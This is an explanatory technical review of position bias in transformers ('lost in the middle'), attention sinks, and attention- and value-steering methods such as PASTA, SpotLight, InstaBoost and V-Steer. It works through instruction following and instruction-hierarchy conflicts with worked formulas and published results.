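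The shape also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was lowest in the middle of a document, but most models were best at filling in missing sentences there. The researchers think this is because sentences near the beginning and end often have a similar framing or summarising style, which makes them easy to confuse, while those in the middle contain more specific facts.

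The effect may have mostly disappeared in short prompts. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of ten items, or 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and detected no penalty for placing information in the middle. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost over 20 points at about the same length, though on a different task. The 2026 test could have missed a small penalty, and an exploratory run with 30 items suggested that burying information does matter in longer prompts.

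*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) traces the preference to training contexts in which a document's position helps predict whether it holds the answer. The paper proves that the best possible reader ignores order when position carries no such information. Its training method, a form of self-distillation (in which a model learns from its own outputs), flattened the curve in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. So the architecture doesn't make a deep U inevitable, though it may still create a tendency that training has to overcome.

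### Many routes from the start, a direct one from the end

The causal mask gives early tokens more ways to influence the last position. With three tokens and two attention layers, information from the first token can reach the third by three routes. It can move there directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through the second token. The second token has two routes and the third has one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count as $\binom{t+x}{x}$ for a token $x$ positions before the last in a network with $t+1$ layers.

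How much travels along these routes depends on the attention weights. Suppose that every token attends evenly to itself and to all earlier tokens. After one layer, a third of the last token's vector comes from each of the three tokens. In the second layer, the last token averages three vectors that are already mixtures. The first of them comes entirely from the first token, the second half from it, and the third a third from it. The first token's share is therefore

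$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=0.611 .$$

Residual connections work in the other direction, because they carry each token's own vector forward without mixing it. If $M$ is the matrix of even causal attention and a fraction $\alpha$ of each layer's output comes from attention, one layer multiplies the vectors by

$$N=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M .$$

The next table applies this to three tokens. It shows how much of the last token's vector comes from each.

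| Layers | From the residual, per layer | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | ½ | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| 4 | ½ | 0.565 | 0.238 | 0.198 |
| 4 | ¾ | 0.310 | 0.208 | 0.482 |

When half of each layer's output comes from the residual connection, two layers are enough to produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. The second token has the least influence because it has fewer routes to the last position than the first token does, and it has no direct residual path there. After four layers, the U becomes a simple preference for the start, and restoring it requires a larger residual share. Whether a deep network has a U therefore depends on how strongly each layer mixes information across positions.

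### Three theories of the U

Wu and colleagues prove that, in attention without residual connections, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. This is the limit of the case in the table's second row, and it holds for any attention weights that stay above some positive minimum.

They then add a position encoding that lowers the logit of a key by $m$ for every token of distance, as in ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE. Up to constant factors, a token $x$ positions back now has a cumulative weight of

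$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

which is largest near $x=t/(e^m-1)$. For 32 layers and $m=0.1$, the maximum is about 295 tokens back. This expression rises to a single peak and then falls, so in a long text it gives a hump, the opposite of a U.

A U did appear in their experiments, but only with some kinds of training data. They trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a final query. When the match in the training data was always either the first or the last item, networks with position encodings did worst in the middle. There was no U when the match was equally likely to be anywhere, or when it was always in the same place.

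In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (February 2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues put the residual connections back, giving each layer $t$ its own mixing weight $\lambda_t$ in place of the constant $\alpha$. Under mild conditions on the attention weights, they prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residuals and any encoding that favours nearby keys shift it towards the end. They also show that Wu and colleagues' collapse onto the first token occurs if the mixing weights add up to an infinite total over infinitely many layers, as they would in the table with any fixed residual share. If the total is finite, later tokens keep some influence.

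They tested the theory on ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They calculated the mixing weights from the lengths of the residual and attention vectors in each model, and used gradients to measure how strongly the predicted next token depended on each input token. They then compared the predicted and measured influence profiles, using a distance scale where 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. The average distance was 0.62 without residuals, 0.60 with the mixing weight fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured weights. Most of these profiles come from texts of 256 tokens, far shorter than the prompts in which people worry about the middle being lost.

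In *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (March 2026), Chowdhury argued that the U exists before any training. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is nearly even and the matrix $N$ describes the network well. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating random vectors leaves them random. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network matched the prediction over 2,048 tokens with a rank correlation of 0.99. Training on billions of tokens did not remove the valley, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

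Chowdhury also describes the middle as a dead zone in which influence shrinks like $1/(H-1)!$ for $H$ layers. That rate is correct for a network without residual connections, but it greatly underestimates the influence when they are present. With 24 layers and half of each layer's output coming from the residual connection, Chowdhury's formula gives an influence density of about 0.0001 halfway through a text, some 18 orders of magnitude above $1/23!$. Trained attention heads could still amplify a signal that weak.

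Other mathematical accounts include *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026), which treats tokens as interacting particles. None of these theories explains accuracy yet. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval for future work, and Chowdhury says that gradient influence doesn't directly measure retrieval.

### Does the stripe cause the advantage of the start?

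These theories describe influence that accumulates over many layers, whereas a stripe is a pattern in a single layer's attention map. In the three-token example with even attention, no layer gives any key extra weight, yet the first token supplies 61% of the last token's vector after two layers.

Wu and colleagues connect the two through what they call center nodes, tokens that can pass information to every other token under the mask. With an ordinary causal mask, only the first token is a center node. If a mask lets the first several tokens attend to one another, all of them are center nodes, and Gu and colleagues had found sinks on all of them in that case. But the theorem is based on attention weights and ignores the length of the value vectors, so it exaggerates the influence of a null stripe.

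Geometry gives the first token influence from the start, but first-token sinks appeared only after the first 1,000 training steps in both Gu and colleagues' small models and the Pythia model that Xiang followed. This timing doesn't support Chowdhury's stronger claim that geometry forces sinks into existence before training puts them to use.

Herasimchyk and colleagues propose no separate mechanism for sinks, and one of their tests suggests that the U can arise without one. For the five models with ALiBi, they kept only the mask and the fixed distance penalties in the attention logits. No key could then attract attention because of its content, so the calculation contained no learned sinks. The predicted profiles still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured ones.

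A model can also have stripes without favouring the start of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B favoured recent passages almost exclusively, even though most of the model's heads have a first-token sink. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions had the full U-shaped curve. In any case, the prompt in this test opens with an instruction, so the sink isn't on the first passage.

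### Correcting attention to the middle

If too little attention causes the poor accuracy in the middle, correcting the attention should raise it. Hsieh and colleagues tried this in 2024 in a paper called *Found in the Middle*. They estimated how much attention each position receives whatever its content, and subtracted that baseline:

$$A_{\text{calibrated}}=A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{baseline}} .$$

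Suppose a relevant passage in the middle of a prompt gets 5% of the attention, where an irrelevant one would get 2%. An irrelevant passage at the start gets 11% because of its position alone, so it seems more important than the relevant passage. Calibration subtracts the baseline for each position, which leaves the relevant passage with 3% and the irrelevant one with zero. According to Chowdhury, calibration substantially improved the use of information in the middle.

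A newer method, SEKA, changes the keys before the model computes any attention. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared the keys of the same words when the prompt asked a relevant question and when it asked an irrelevant one. In some heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. SEKA strengthens the part of a key that lies along such directions:

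$$k'=k+\tfrac12\left(g^{+}P^{+}k+g^{-}P^{-}k\right).$$

Here $P^{+}$ projects the key onto the directions most associated with relevance, $P^{-}$ projects it onto the directions least associated with relevance, and $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ set the strength of each projection. The edit adds a term to the logits of the chosen tokens, and the size of that term depends on the query.

Li and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 models with 30 passages per question. Steering roughly the 5th to the 25th passage inverted the U-shaped curve, making accuracy highest in the middle. In the 8-billion-parameter model, editing between 41 and 48 key heads flattened the curve with little loss at the ends. The method boosted every passage in that range, including the distractors, without using any information about which one held the answer. This is good evidence that attention causes at least part of the curve.

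More attention didn't always help, though. Applying SEKA to all 30 passages slightly deepened the U-shaped accuracy curve in some cases. PASTA, an older method that rescales attention weights after the softmax, generally made the model less accurate, whether it was applied to the middle passages or to all of them. SEKA's advantage may come from strengthening the features that heads use to identify relevant text.

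### Sorting documents by attention

Another remedy reorders the documents instead of changing the model's attention. Attention sorting, a method from 2023, measures how much attention each document gets when the model produces its first output token. It then sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, where many models use information best, and repeats the process several times. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single sort is enough after correcting for position bias. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors reviewed.

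Each prompt had about 28,000 tokens, and only one of its documents contained the answer. For each prompt, the system estimated a baseline curve from the documents that received little attention, on the assumption that nearly all of them were irrelevant. It then subtracted this baseline from each document's attention for one model and divided by it for the other.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
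|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83% | 35.83% |
| One sort | 94.83% | 47.17% |
| One sort with correction | 94.83% | 55.83% |
| Five sorts | 95.50% | 70.67% |

In the second model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. The researchers had chosen the correction's settings using the same questions on which they reported results, which should have made it look more effective. They conclude that repeated sorting does something beyond correcting for position. Their baseline may also have been a poor estimate, in which case a better correction could close more of the gap.

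In the first model, a single sort by raw attention moved the answer document to an average position of 164.86 out of about 166, so it was already getting nearly the most attention of any document, wherever it had started. Yet before sorting, the model still answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly. In those cases, the document apparently had enough attention relative to the distractors, but it may have had too little in absolute terms, or the later layers may have made poor use of what the heads retrieved.

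### Moving the instruction instead of the fact

A U-shaped curve for how accurately a model retrieves facts from different positions in a prompt doesn't imply the same curve for how well it follows instructions. When a model answers a question, words in the question can match the relevant passage, and the model needs that passage only once. A rule such as "begin every function with this comment" has to take effect repeatedly, even though it may share no words with the text the model is writing. Later tokens can also carry information about the rule forward.

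McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such a rule. Coding agents read a project's conventions from a text file at the start of each session. The instruction was to start every new or modified function with a fixed comment, and McMillan placed it on line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 of a 250-line file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did five coding tasks ten times for each position. Without the file, none of 524 functions had the comment.

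| Line of the instruction | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

The results show no U-shaped curve, and the slight advantage of the top line was not statistically significant. The experiment rules out differences above about six points, so a curve as deep as GPT-3.5-Turbo's would have been obvious, but one as shallow as Claude-1.3's could have been missed. All five positions were also near the start of the session, before the code that the agent later wrote, so the result is little evidence about how models treat an instruction in the middle of a conversation.

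Compliance depended much more on the task, ranging from 45.1% to 84.4%. It also fell within sessions, with each additional function lowering the odds of including the comment by 5.6% on average, or 44% over ten functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis. Dilution might explain part of it, but the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend.

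Position within a list of instructions seems to matter just as little. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and found that compliance fell as the list grew. Across models, instructions in the middle generally did no worse than the first or the last, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that compliance fell because longer lists have more items in the middle.

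When two instructions conflict, models usually follow the later one. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed contradictory instructions inside realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, a user's request and a file that a tool returned. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode. When an operator's rule came first, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it 76% to 85% of the time if the instructions stood alone, but only 46% to 70% of the time inside the longer text. One possible explanation in the paper is that the rule had become a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt. These results show a recency effect, but comparing two instructions can't reveal a U-shaped pattern, in which the middle is used least.

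Compliance can also depend on the kind of message that contains an instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions about how to carry out a task in the system prompt, the user's message and a tool description, and also tested repeating them. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instructions were in the tool description to 65% when they were repeated. These placements differ in authority as well as location, so the range isn't purely an effect of position. The content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its placement.

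The middle's disadvantage is clearest when the entire task is placed there. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) hid a school mathematics problem in filler text and tested nine models. With the problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 4% for a Qwen model, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 40% for Kimi K2.5. Stating the problem twice in the middle raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92%, but left Qwen at 4%. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end.

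These models may have failed to identify which part of the text was the task, rather than failed to retain what it said. In the main comparison the filler included solutions, so little marked an unsolved problem in the middle as the one to answer. Most chat prompts avoid this because they end with the user's request. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers repeated the test with a copy of the problem added at the end, using four models that had done worse with the problem in the middle. The copy fully restored accuracy in two of them, while the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

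## What happens when attention to instructions is increased

Adding the same positive number to an instruction's attention logits for every later query brightens the instruction's columns in the attention map. Ordinary instruction words seem to lack such a stripe, so adding one tests whether the extra attention makes a model comply. Xiang's length-dependent boosts kept a model writing in French, and SEKA improved answers drawn from the middle of a prompt, which suggests that extra attention can have this effect. Three other methods apply the idea to a wider range of instructions.

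### Three rules for boosting an instruction

Each method multiplies the weights on the instruction by some factor $M$, relative to the other tokens, and rescales the row so that it sums to one. An instruction with attention mass $m$ ends up with

$$m'=\frac{M\,m}{M\,m+1-m}.$$

Multiplying a weight by $M$ before rescaling has the same effect as adding $\ln M$ to its logit. The methods differ in how they choose $M$ and which heads they change.

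*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, the oldest of the three methods. PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the instruction by 0.01 in a chosen set of heads. After rescaling, this is equivalent to $M=100$, or a bias of 4.6. To choose the heads, the researchers steered each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA-7B, this left between 25 and 86 of 1,024 heads. The search takes about two hours, according to Li and colleagues, while selecting heads by SEKA's method takes a minute or two.

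In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) introduce SpotLight, which changes every head in every layer and so doesn't require a search for which heads to change. It applies only to queries whose attention to the instruction is below a target share $\psi^*$. If the current share is $\psi$, SpotLight adds $\ln(\psi^*/\psi)$ to the attention logits of the instruction's tokens.

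This rule falls slightly short of its target. Suppose the instruction has a mass of 0.10 and the target is 0.30. The bias is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, which triples the instruction's weight to 0.30. The other tokens still have 0.90, so the total is 1.20, and rescaling leaves the instruction with only 0.25. Reaching 0.30 takes a bias of

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70}-\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx 1.35 .$$

Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share is $\psi^*/(1+\psi^*-\psi)$. At the target of 0.10 they used in their main experiments, the new share is at least 0.0909, so the shortfall hardly matters.

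InstaBoost is simpler still. In *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025) add one constant $B$ to every instruction logit in all heads and layers, regardless of how much attention the instructions already receive. The multiplier is therefore $M=e^B$. They tuned $M$ on separate examples for each task, up to 20 ($B \approx 3.0$).

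### Whether the boost includes the first token

In many heads the first token is an attention sink with a value close to zero, so including it in the boosted span changes what the boost does. PASTA's two instruction tasks put the instruction at the end of the prompt, so the first token is outside the span and PASTA scales it down. SpotLight also leaves it out, because it boosts only the list of instructions and not the sentence or tags that introduce it. InstaBoost's formula, taken literally, boosts the sink too, because it covers the first $K$ positions, where $K$ is the length of the instruction. If a start token or chat header comes before the instruction, those positions also leave out the instruction's last words.

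The table applies each rule to a head that gives most of its attention to the first token.

| Rule | First token | Instruction | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| PASTA | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| SpotLight, target 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| InstaBoost, $M=10$, first token boosted | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| InstaBoost, $M=10$, first token left out | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

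Before any change, this head is nearly idle, with only 0.20 of its attention on tokens that contribute something. PASTA raises that share to 0.87, nearly all of it on the instruction. Boosting the sink along with the instruction lowers the share instead. The sink takes most of the increase, the instruction gains one percentage point, and the other text loses almost nine tenths of its attention. The instruction still gains tenfold relative to the other text, but mainly because the head now passes on less of that text.

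SpotLight's choice of span also affects when it intervenes. If the span included the first token, this head would appear to give the instruction 0.85 of its attention, and SpotLight would not intervene.

### How much compliance improves

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In one task, the prompt contained a short biography followed by an instruction to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. They scored separately whether the output was valid JSON and whether it named the right occupation. The last column shows results when they chose the heads using only other tasks.

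| Model and score | Instruction alone | Three worked examples | PASTA | PASTA, heads from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, valid JSON | 60.0% | 84.9% | 96.6% | 88.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, right occupation | 54.9% | 73.6% | 85.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-J, valid JSON | 28.8% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-J, right occupation | 25.1% | 72.7% | 18.6% | 34.7% |

PASTA made both models much better at producing valid JSON. But when the heads were chosen partly using this task, GPT-J gave the right occupation less often than without PASTA, even though over 90% of its outputs were valid JSON. On a second task, which asked the models to replace "he" and "she" with "they", success rose from 71.8% to 96.4% in LLaMA-7B and from 39.9% to 93.0% in GPT-J. Putting asterisks or quotation marks around the instruction mostly made results worse. The share of LLaMA-7B's outputs that were valid JSON fell to 18.6%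 with asterisks and 4.6% with quotation marks.

These are old models with little or no training in following instructions, so they had a lot of room to improve. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval. With SpotLight, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. With PASTA, the change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3. On prompts with ten instructions, the unmodified models followed all ten only 10% to 21% of the time, and SpotLight added 3 to 8 points.

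In the IFEval experiment, Llama-3.1-8B followed 55% of the individual instructions without SpotLight and 62% with it. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, measured 82.4% for the same unmodified model, under a stricter scoring rule. Venkateswaran and Contractor had used another language model to rewrite the prompts and put the instructions in a separate list, which might have made them harder to follow. Some of SpotLight's gain could therefore come from offsetting the effects of this rewriting.

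SpotLight also helped when the instructions were further back. In five-turn conversations with five instructions at the start, accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% in the unmodified models and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop to around 5% in the models tested this way, and adding SpotLight worked better than repetition alone.

On a benchmark with several kinds of requirement, SpotLight helped most with structure, such as templates and punctuation, and somewhat with topic and style. It did not improve results on requirements such as being helpful or supportive. A model that already attends to such a requirement may still be unable to meet it.

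Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on 15 tasks, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Thirteen of the tasks used ordinary instructions, such as answering a question as if feeling sad, playing a character who seeks wealth or power, completing a sentence politely, or answering correctly. They also tried several methods that add a vector to the residual stream instead of changing attention. The table gives the best of these vector methods for each group of tasks.

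| Method | Emotions | Characters | Polite completions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| Instruction alone | 69.3% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| Best added vector | 52.7% | 58.5% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| PASTA | 82.3% | 88.5% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| SpotLight | 92.7% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstaBoost | 88.0% | 92.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |

InstaBoost was the most reliable of the three, although SpotLight did better on emotions. The gains were largest where the instruction alone often failed. InstaBoost raised success from 50% to 92% for fear and from 60% to 94% for sadness. Boosting the instruction to answer correctly changed nothing, as expected, since attention to those words can't supply a missing fact. A second model, Gemma-7B, showed similar gains on emotions. On open questions, boosting raised Gemma-7B's success at playing a character who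 seeks wealth from 38% to 84%, but didn't improve its success at playing one who seeks power.

### Which heads to boost

The best number of heads to change differed between PASTA and SpotLight. Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head with PASTA made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than no steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that SpotLight worked best when it changed all heads, and that changing only one layer, or one head in one layer, often lowered accuracy.

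The strength of the boost probably explains the conflict. PASTA multiplies the instruction's weight by 100 in each head it steers, so applying it everywhere would make nearly every idle head attend strongly to the instruction, as in the first table. SpotLight with a target of 0.10 only boosts heads that give the instruction less than that share of their attention, and it leaves most of the attention where it was. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that steering all heads amplifies the instruction at the expense of other information the model needs. As they steered more heads, compliance rose, but beyond a certain point the answers became less accurate and less fluent. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

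Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that adding a bias before the softmax works better than reweighting the attention afterwards. The two operations are identical if they use the same multiplier and the reweighted row sums to one, so the measured difference must come from something else, perhaps from how much attention each version moved to the instruction.

### What boosting costs

Guardieiro and colleagues had another language model rate the fluency of the answers from 0 to 2. In the results for sadness, the three methods differ markedly in how they trade fluency for compliance.

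| Method | Answers that expressed sadness | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 60% | 1.82 |
| PASTA | 92% | 1.80 |
| InstaBoost | 94% | 1.48 |
| SpotLight | 98% | 1.04 |

InstaBoost and SpotLight were tuned for the highest success rate that kept average fluency at 1 or more, a threshold that allows considerable loss of fluency. PASTA ran at a fixed strength and lost almost no fluency here. Its success rate was only slightly lower, so the ranking of the methods depends on how much one values fluency.

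A strong boost can also make the model stop answering the question. When the researchers asked for a definition of art in a sad tone, SpotLight with a target of 0.2 produced a sad definition. With a target of 0.4, the output only described feeling sad and never mentioned art. With InstaBoost, the model still answered at a multiplier of 19, though less fluently than at 3.

These problems may not appear at SpotLight's usual target of 0.10. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared answers with and without SpotLight using a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. On three sets of ordinary instructions, SpotLight's answers scored higher 49% to 58% of the time, with no sign of a general loss in quality.

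Boosting also slows the model down. Fast attention software avoids storing the full table of weights, but boosting methods need the weights or logits to change them. On IFEval, SpotLight increased the average time per answer from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues found that attention steering made the same model take 2.4 times as long to generate each token.

### A theory of competing rules

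The revised InstaBoost paper offers a theory of why a boost helps and why too much of it hurts. The theory builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that describes a prompt as a set of if-then rules. At each step the model holds a list of facts, each either true or false. It attends to the rules whose conditions those facts meet and adds up their conclusions. A total of at least 2/3 makes a fact true, a total of at most 1/3 leaves it false, and the theory makes no prediction for totals in between.

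Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rows apply at some step. The competing rows include rules from the user's text as well as the facts the model has derived so far. With a bias of $B$ on the instruction, one instruction rule and one competing rule push their conclusions up by

$$\frac{\mu\,e^{B}}{m\,e^{B}+k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mu}{m\,e^{B}+k},$$

where $\mu$ is the strength with which values write to the list of facts. The boost raises the first quantity and lowers the second, because both kinds of rule draw on the same unit of attention.

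Lowering the second quantity helps when a competing rule contradicts the instruction, because that rule must then be stronger to win. But most of what a user writes doesn't contradict the instruction and still has to influence the answer, as the question about art does. The next table shows the case of one instruction rule, four competing rows and $\mu=5$, where a single user rule supports the fact in question.

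| Multiplier $e^B$ | Push from the instruction | Push from the user's rule | Does the user's rule take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Undetermined |
| 12 | 3.75 | 0.31 | No |

At a multiplier of 12, the model follows the instruction but no longer draws the conclusion that the user's text supports. This matches the answer that expressed sadness and ignored art. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that user rules keep working as long as their push stays above 2/3, with a small allowance for stray attention. A larger $\mu$ would guarantee this, but someone boosting a model that is already trained can't choose $\mu$.

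The theory also predicts dilution. Every reasoning step adds another competing row, so a fixed boost weakens over time.

The proofs make strong assumptions. They assume that all applicable rules have the same logit and that every other rule has a logit lower by at least $\lambda$. The bias must be smaller than $\lambda$, or rules whose conditions aren't met would compete with those that apply. In a chat, a rule about dates might then affect sentences that contain no dates. The rules also belong to a simple form of logic that can't express tone or style, though sadness is one of the main test cases. The theory leaves out the attention sink, which can absorb much of the boost in a real head.

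Guardieiro and colleagues use the theory to explain why SpotLight loses relevance sooner than InstaBoost. They prove that a high enough target leaves the user's rules too little attention to take effect. The proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target, but SpotLight's formula keeps it below the target. A very large $B$ would also leave the user's text too little attention, so the theorem alone doesn't favour InstaBoost. The more important difference may be that SpotLight's multiplier has no upper limit. With a target of 0.4, a head that gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention gets a multiplier of 400. InstaBoost's multiplier never exceeds 20, so a head that has little to do with the instruction keeps more of its usual function.

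### Scaling values instead of attention

A head can attend strongly to an instruction and still add little that favours following it. Zeng and colleagues start from this point in V-Steer, a method from July 2026 for cases where a system prompt and a user message give conflicting instructions. They split the logit of the model's next token $y$ into contributions from single prompt tokens. The contribution of token $t$ through one head is

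$$c_t=A_{T,t}\;\big(r_y\cdot W_O\,v_t\big),$$

where $T$ is the last position of the prompt and $r_y$ is the vector the model uses to score $y$. The first factor is the attention weight, and the second measures how far the token's value pushes towards $y$. Because an attention weight can't exceed one, no amount of attention can raise the contribution above the second factor.

V-Steer scales the values in the KV cache without changing the weights. It multiplies the values for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25, but only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the next token. In the following example, the system's instruction gets half as much attention as the user's, and its values have one fifth as much effect.

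| Change | System instruction | User instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 | 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.200 |
| System's attention raised to 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.060 | 0.156 × 1.0 = 0.156 |
| Values scaled by 3.5 and 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| Attention scaled by 3.5 and 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

Tripling the attention to the system's instruction isn't enough here. Scaling attention by V-Steer's factors would be enough, and it gives the same ratio between the two instructions as scaling the values. So V-Steer overcomes weak values no better than attention steering with equal multipliers. Its advantage is that changing one token's value leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged, while changing the attention to one token also changes the rest of the row through the softmax. It also matters less whether the scaled span includes the first token, because that token's value is almost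 zero and stays so when multiplied by 3.5.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on pairs of contradictory instructions that a program can check, such as answering in English or in French. Without steering, two Llama models and one Qwen model followed the system prompt 4% to 18% of the time. V-Steer raised this to between 70% and 92%. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model to always follow the constraint never raised the rate above 32%. Steering attention with PASTA's reweighting, which the researchers tuned with equal effort, reached 58% to 79% and did worse than V-Steer in every setting. The comparison supports their choice to steer values rather than attention, but attention steering still achieved most of the gain.

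V-Steer's effect depended on which attention heads were changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance reached 79% to 86% when only the heads V-Steer selected were changed. Changing all heads added at most 1.4 points and raised the share of repetitive, broken answers from 0.02% to 0.29%. Changing only the unselected heads left compliance at 5% to 16%.

The method also worked in the opposite direction. In prompts where people of different authority, such as a chief executive and an intern, made contradictory requests, the researchers boosted the intern's request and suppressed the executive's. Across three kinds of authority, the models followed the more authoritative request 31% to 61% of the time before the change and 8% to 23% after it. The effect therefore depends on which text the method boosts, and general damage to the model can't explain it.

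On a broader benchmark with several sources of instructions, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with formatting rules in single-turn prompts from 14.5% to 77.1%. It had almost no effect when the conflicting instruction was in the output of a tool.

A simpler version boosts the entire system prompt and suppresses the entire user message. This lowers accuracy more, because the user message also contains the task. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 66.1 to 57.6, but limiting the suppression to a quarter of full strength reduced the loss to 1.9 points. The model followed the system prompt in 82.9% of conflicts with full suppression, 60.6% with a quarter, and 42.5% with none. About half of the improvement therefore came from weakening the user message rather than strengthening the system prompt.

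### From boosted models to ordinary ones

These experiments establish that more attention to an instruction can cause more compliance, but not that an unmodified model complies by attending strongly to its instructions. A boosted head may give an instruction ten times its usual attention, and the model's response to that is weak evidence of what it does with the usual amount.

V-Steer is a reason for caution because it raises compliance without directly increasing any attention weight. Similarly, after training, one of the robot models that Ji and colleagues studied followed instructions far more often, with no significant change in its attention to the words that mattered.

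It is also unclear how the extra attention affects the answer. SpotLight and InstaBoost change attention for every query after the instruction, including those of later prompt tokens. Relays in the prompt could therefore take in more of the instruction and pass it on, even if the answer tokens gained little from attending to it directly. This can't explain V-Steer's results, because V-Steer edits the cache only after the model has processed the prompt. Its gains must come from answer tokens that use the edited values, or from later answer tokens that attend to those tokens. So when instructions conflict, the information the model retrieves while writing the answer can determine which one it follows.

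Finding out how much an unmodified model depends on this route requires taking away attention it already pays, as attention knockout does.

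## What happens to instructions when most keys are dropped

Engineers routinely remove some of the attention computation from unmodified models to save time and memory. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 30 minutes to process a million-token prompt on one Nvidia A100 chip, and that most of that time went on attention. The KV cache also takes up memory, and it grows with every token. Methods that reduce this time or memory use mostly keep the keys that draw the most attention and skip or delete the others, so they also test what a model can still do with little more than its stripes.

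### Finding the strongest lines

MInference speeds up prefilling, the stage in which a model processes the prompt before it starts to write. Jiang and colleagues first found that in LLaMA-3-8B, 4,096 columns out of about 128,000 received 96.8% of the attention. With a different prompt, the same column positions received only 83.7%. Some stripes therefore stay in place, as the first-token sink does, while others change position from prompt to prompt.

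Both figures include attention to the first token, the sink, which makes the losses look small. If that token took 60% of the attention, the chosen columns would miss 8% of the remaining attention on the first prompt and 41% on the second.

Because many columns move, the method has to find them afresh for each prompt. In heads with strong vertical lines and slashes, it works as follows:

1. The last 64 queries of the prompt score every key.
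2. The method adds up the resulting weights down each column and along each diagonal.
3. It keeps a set number of columns and diagonals with the highest totals.
4. All queries in the prompt then compute attention only on those lines.

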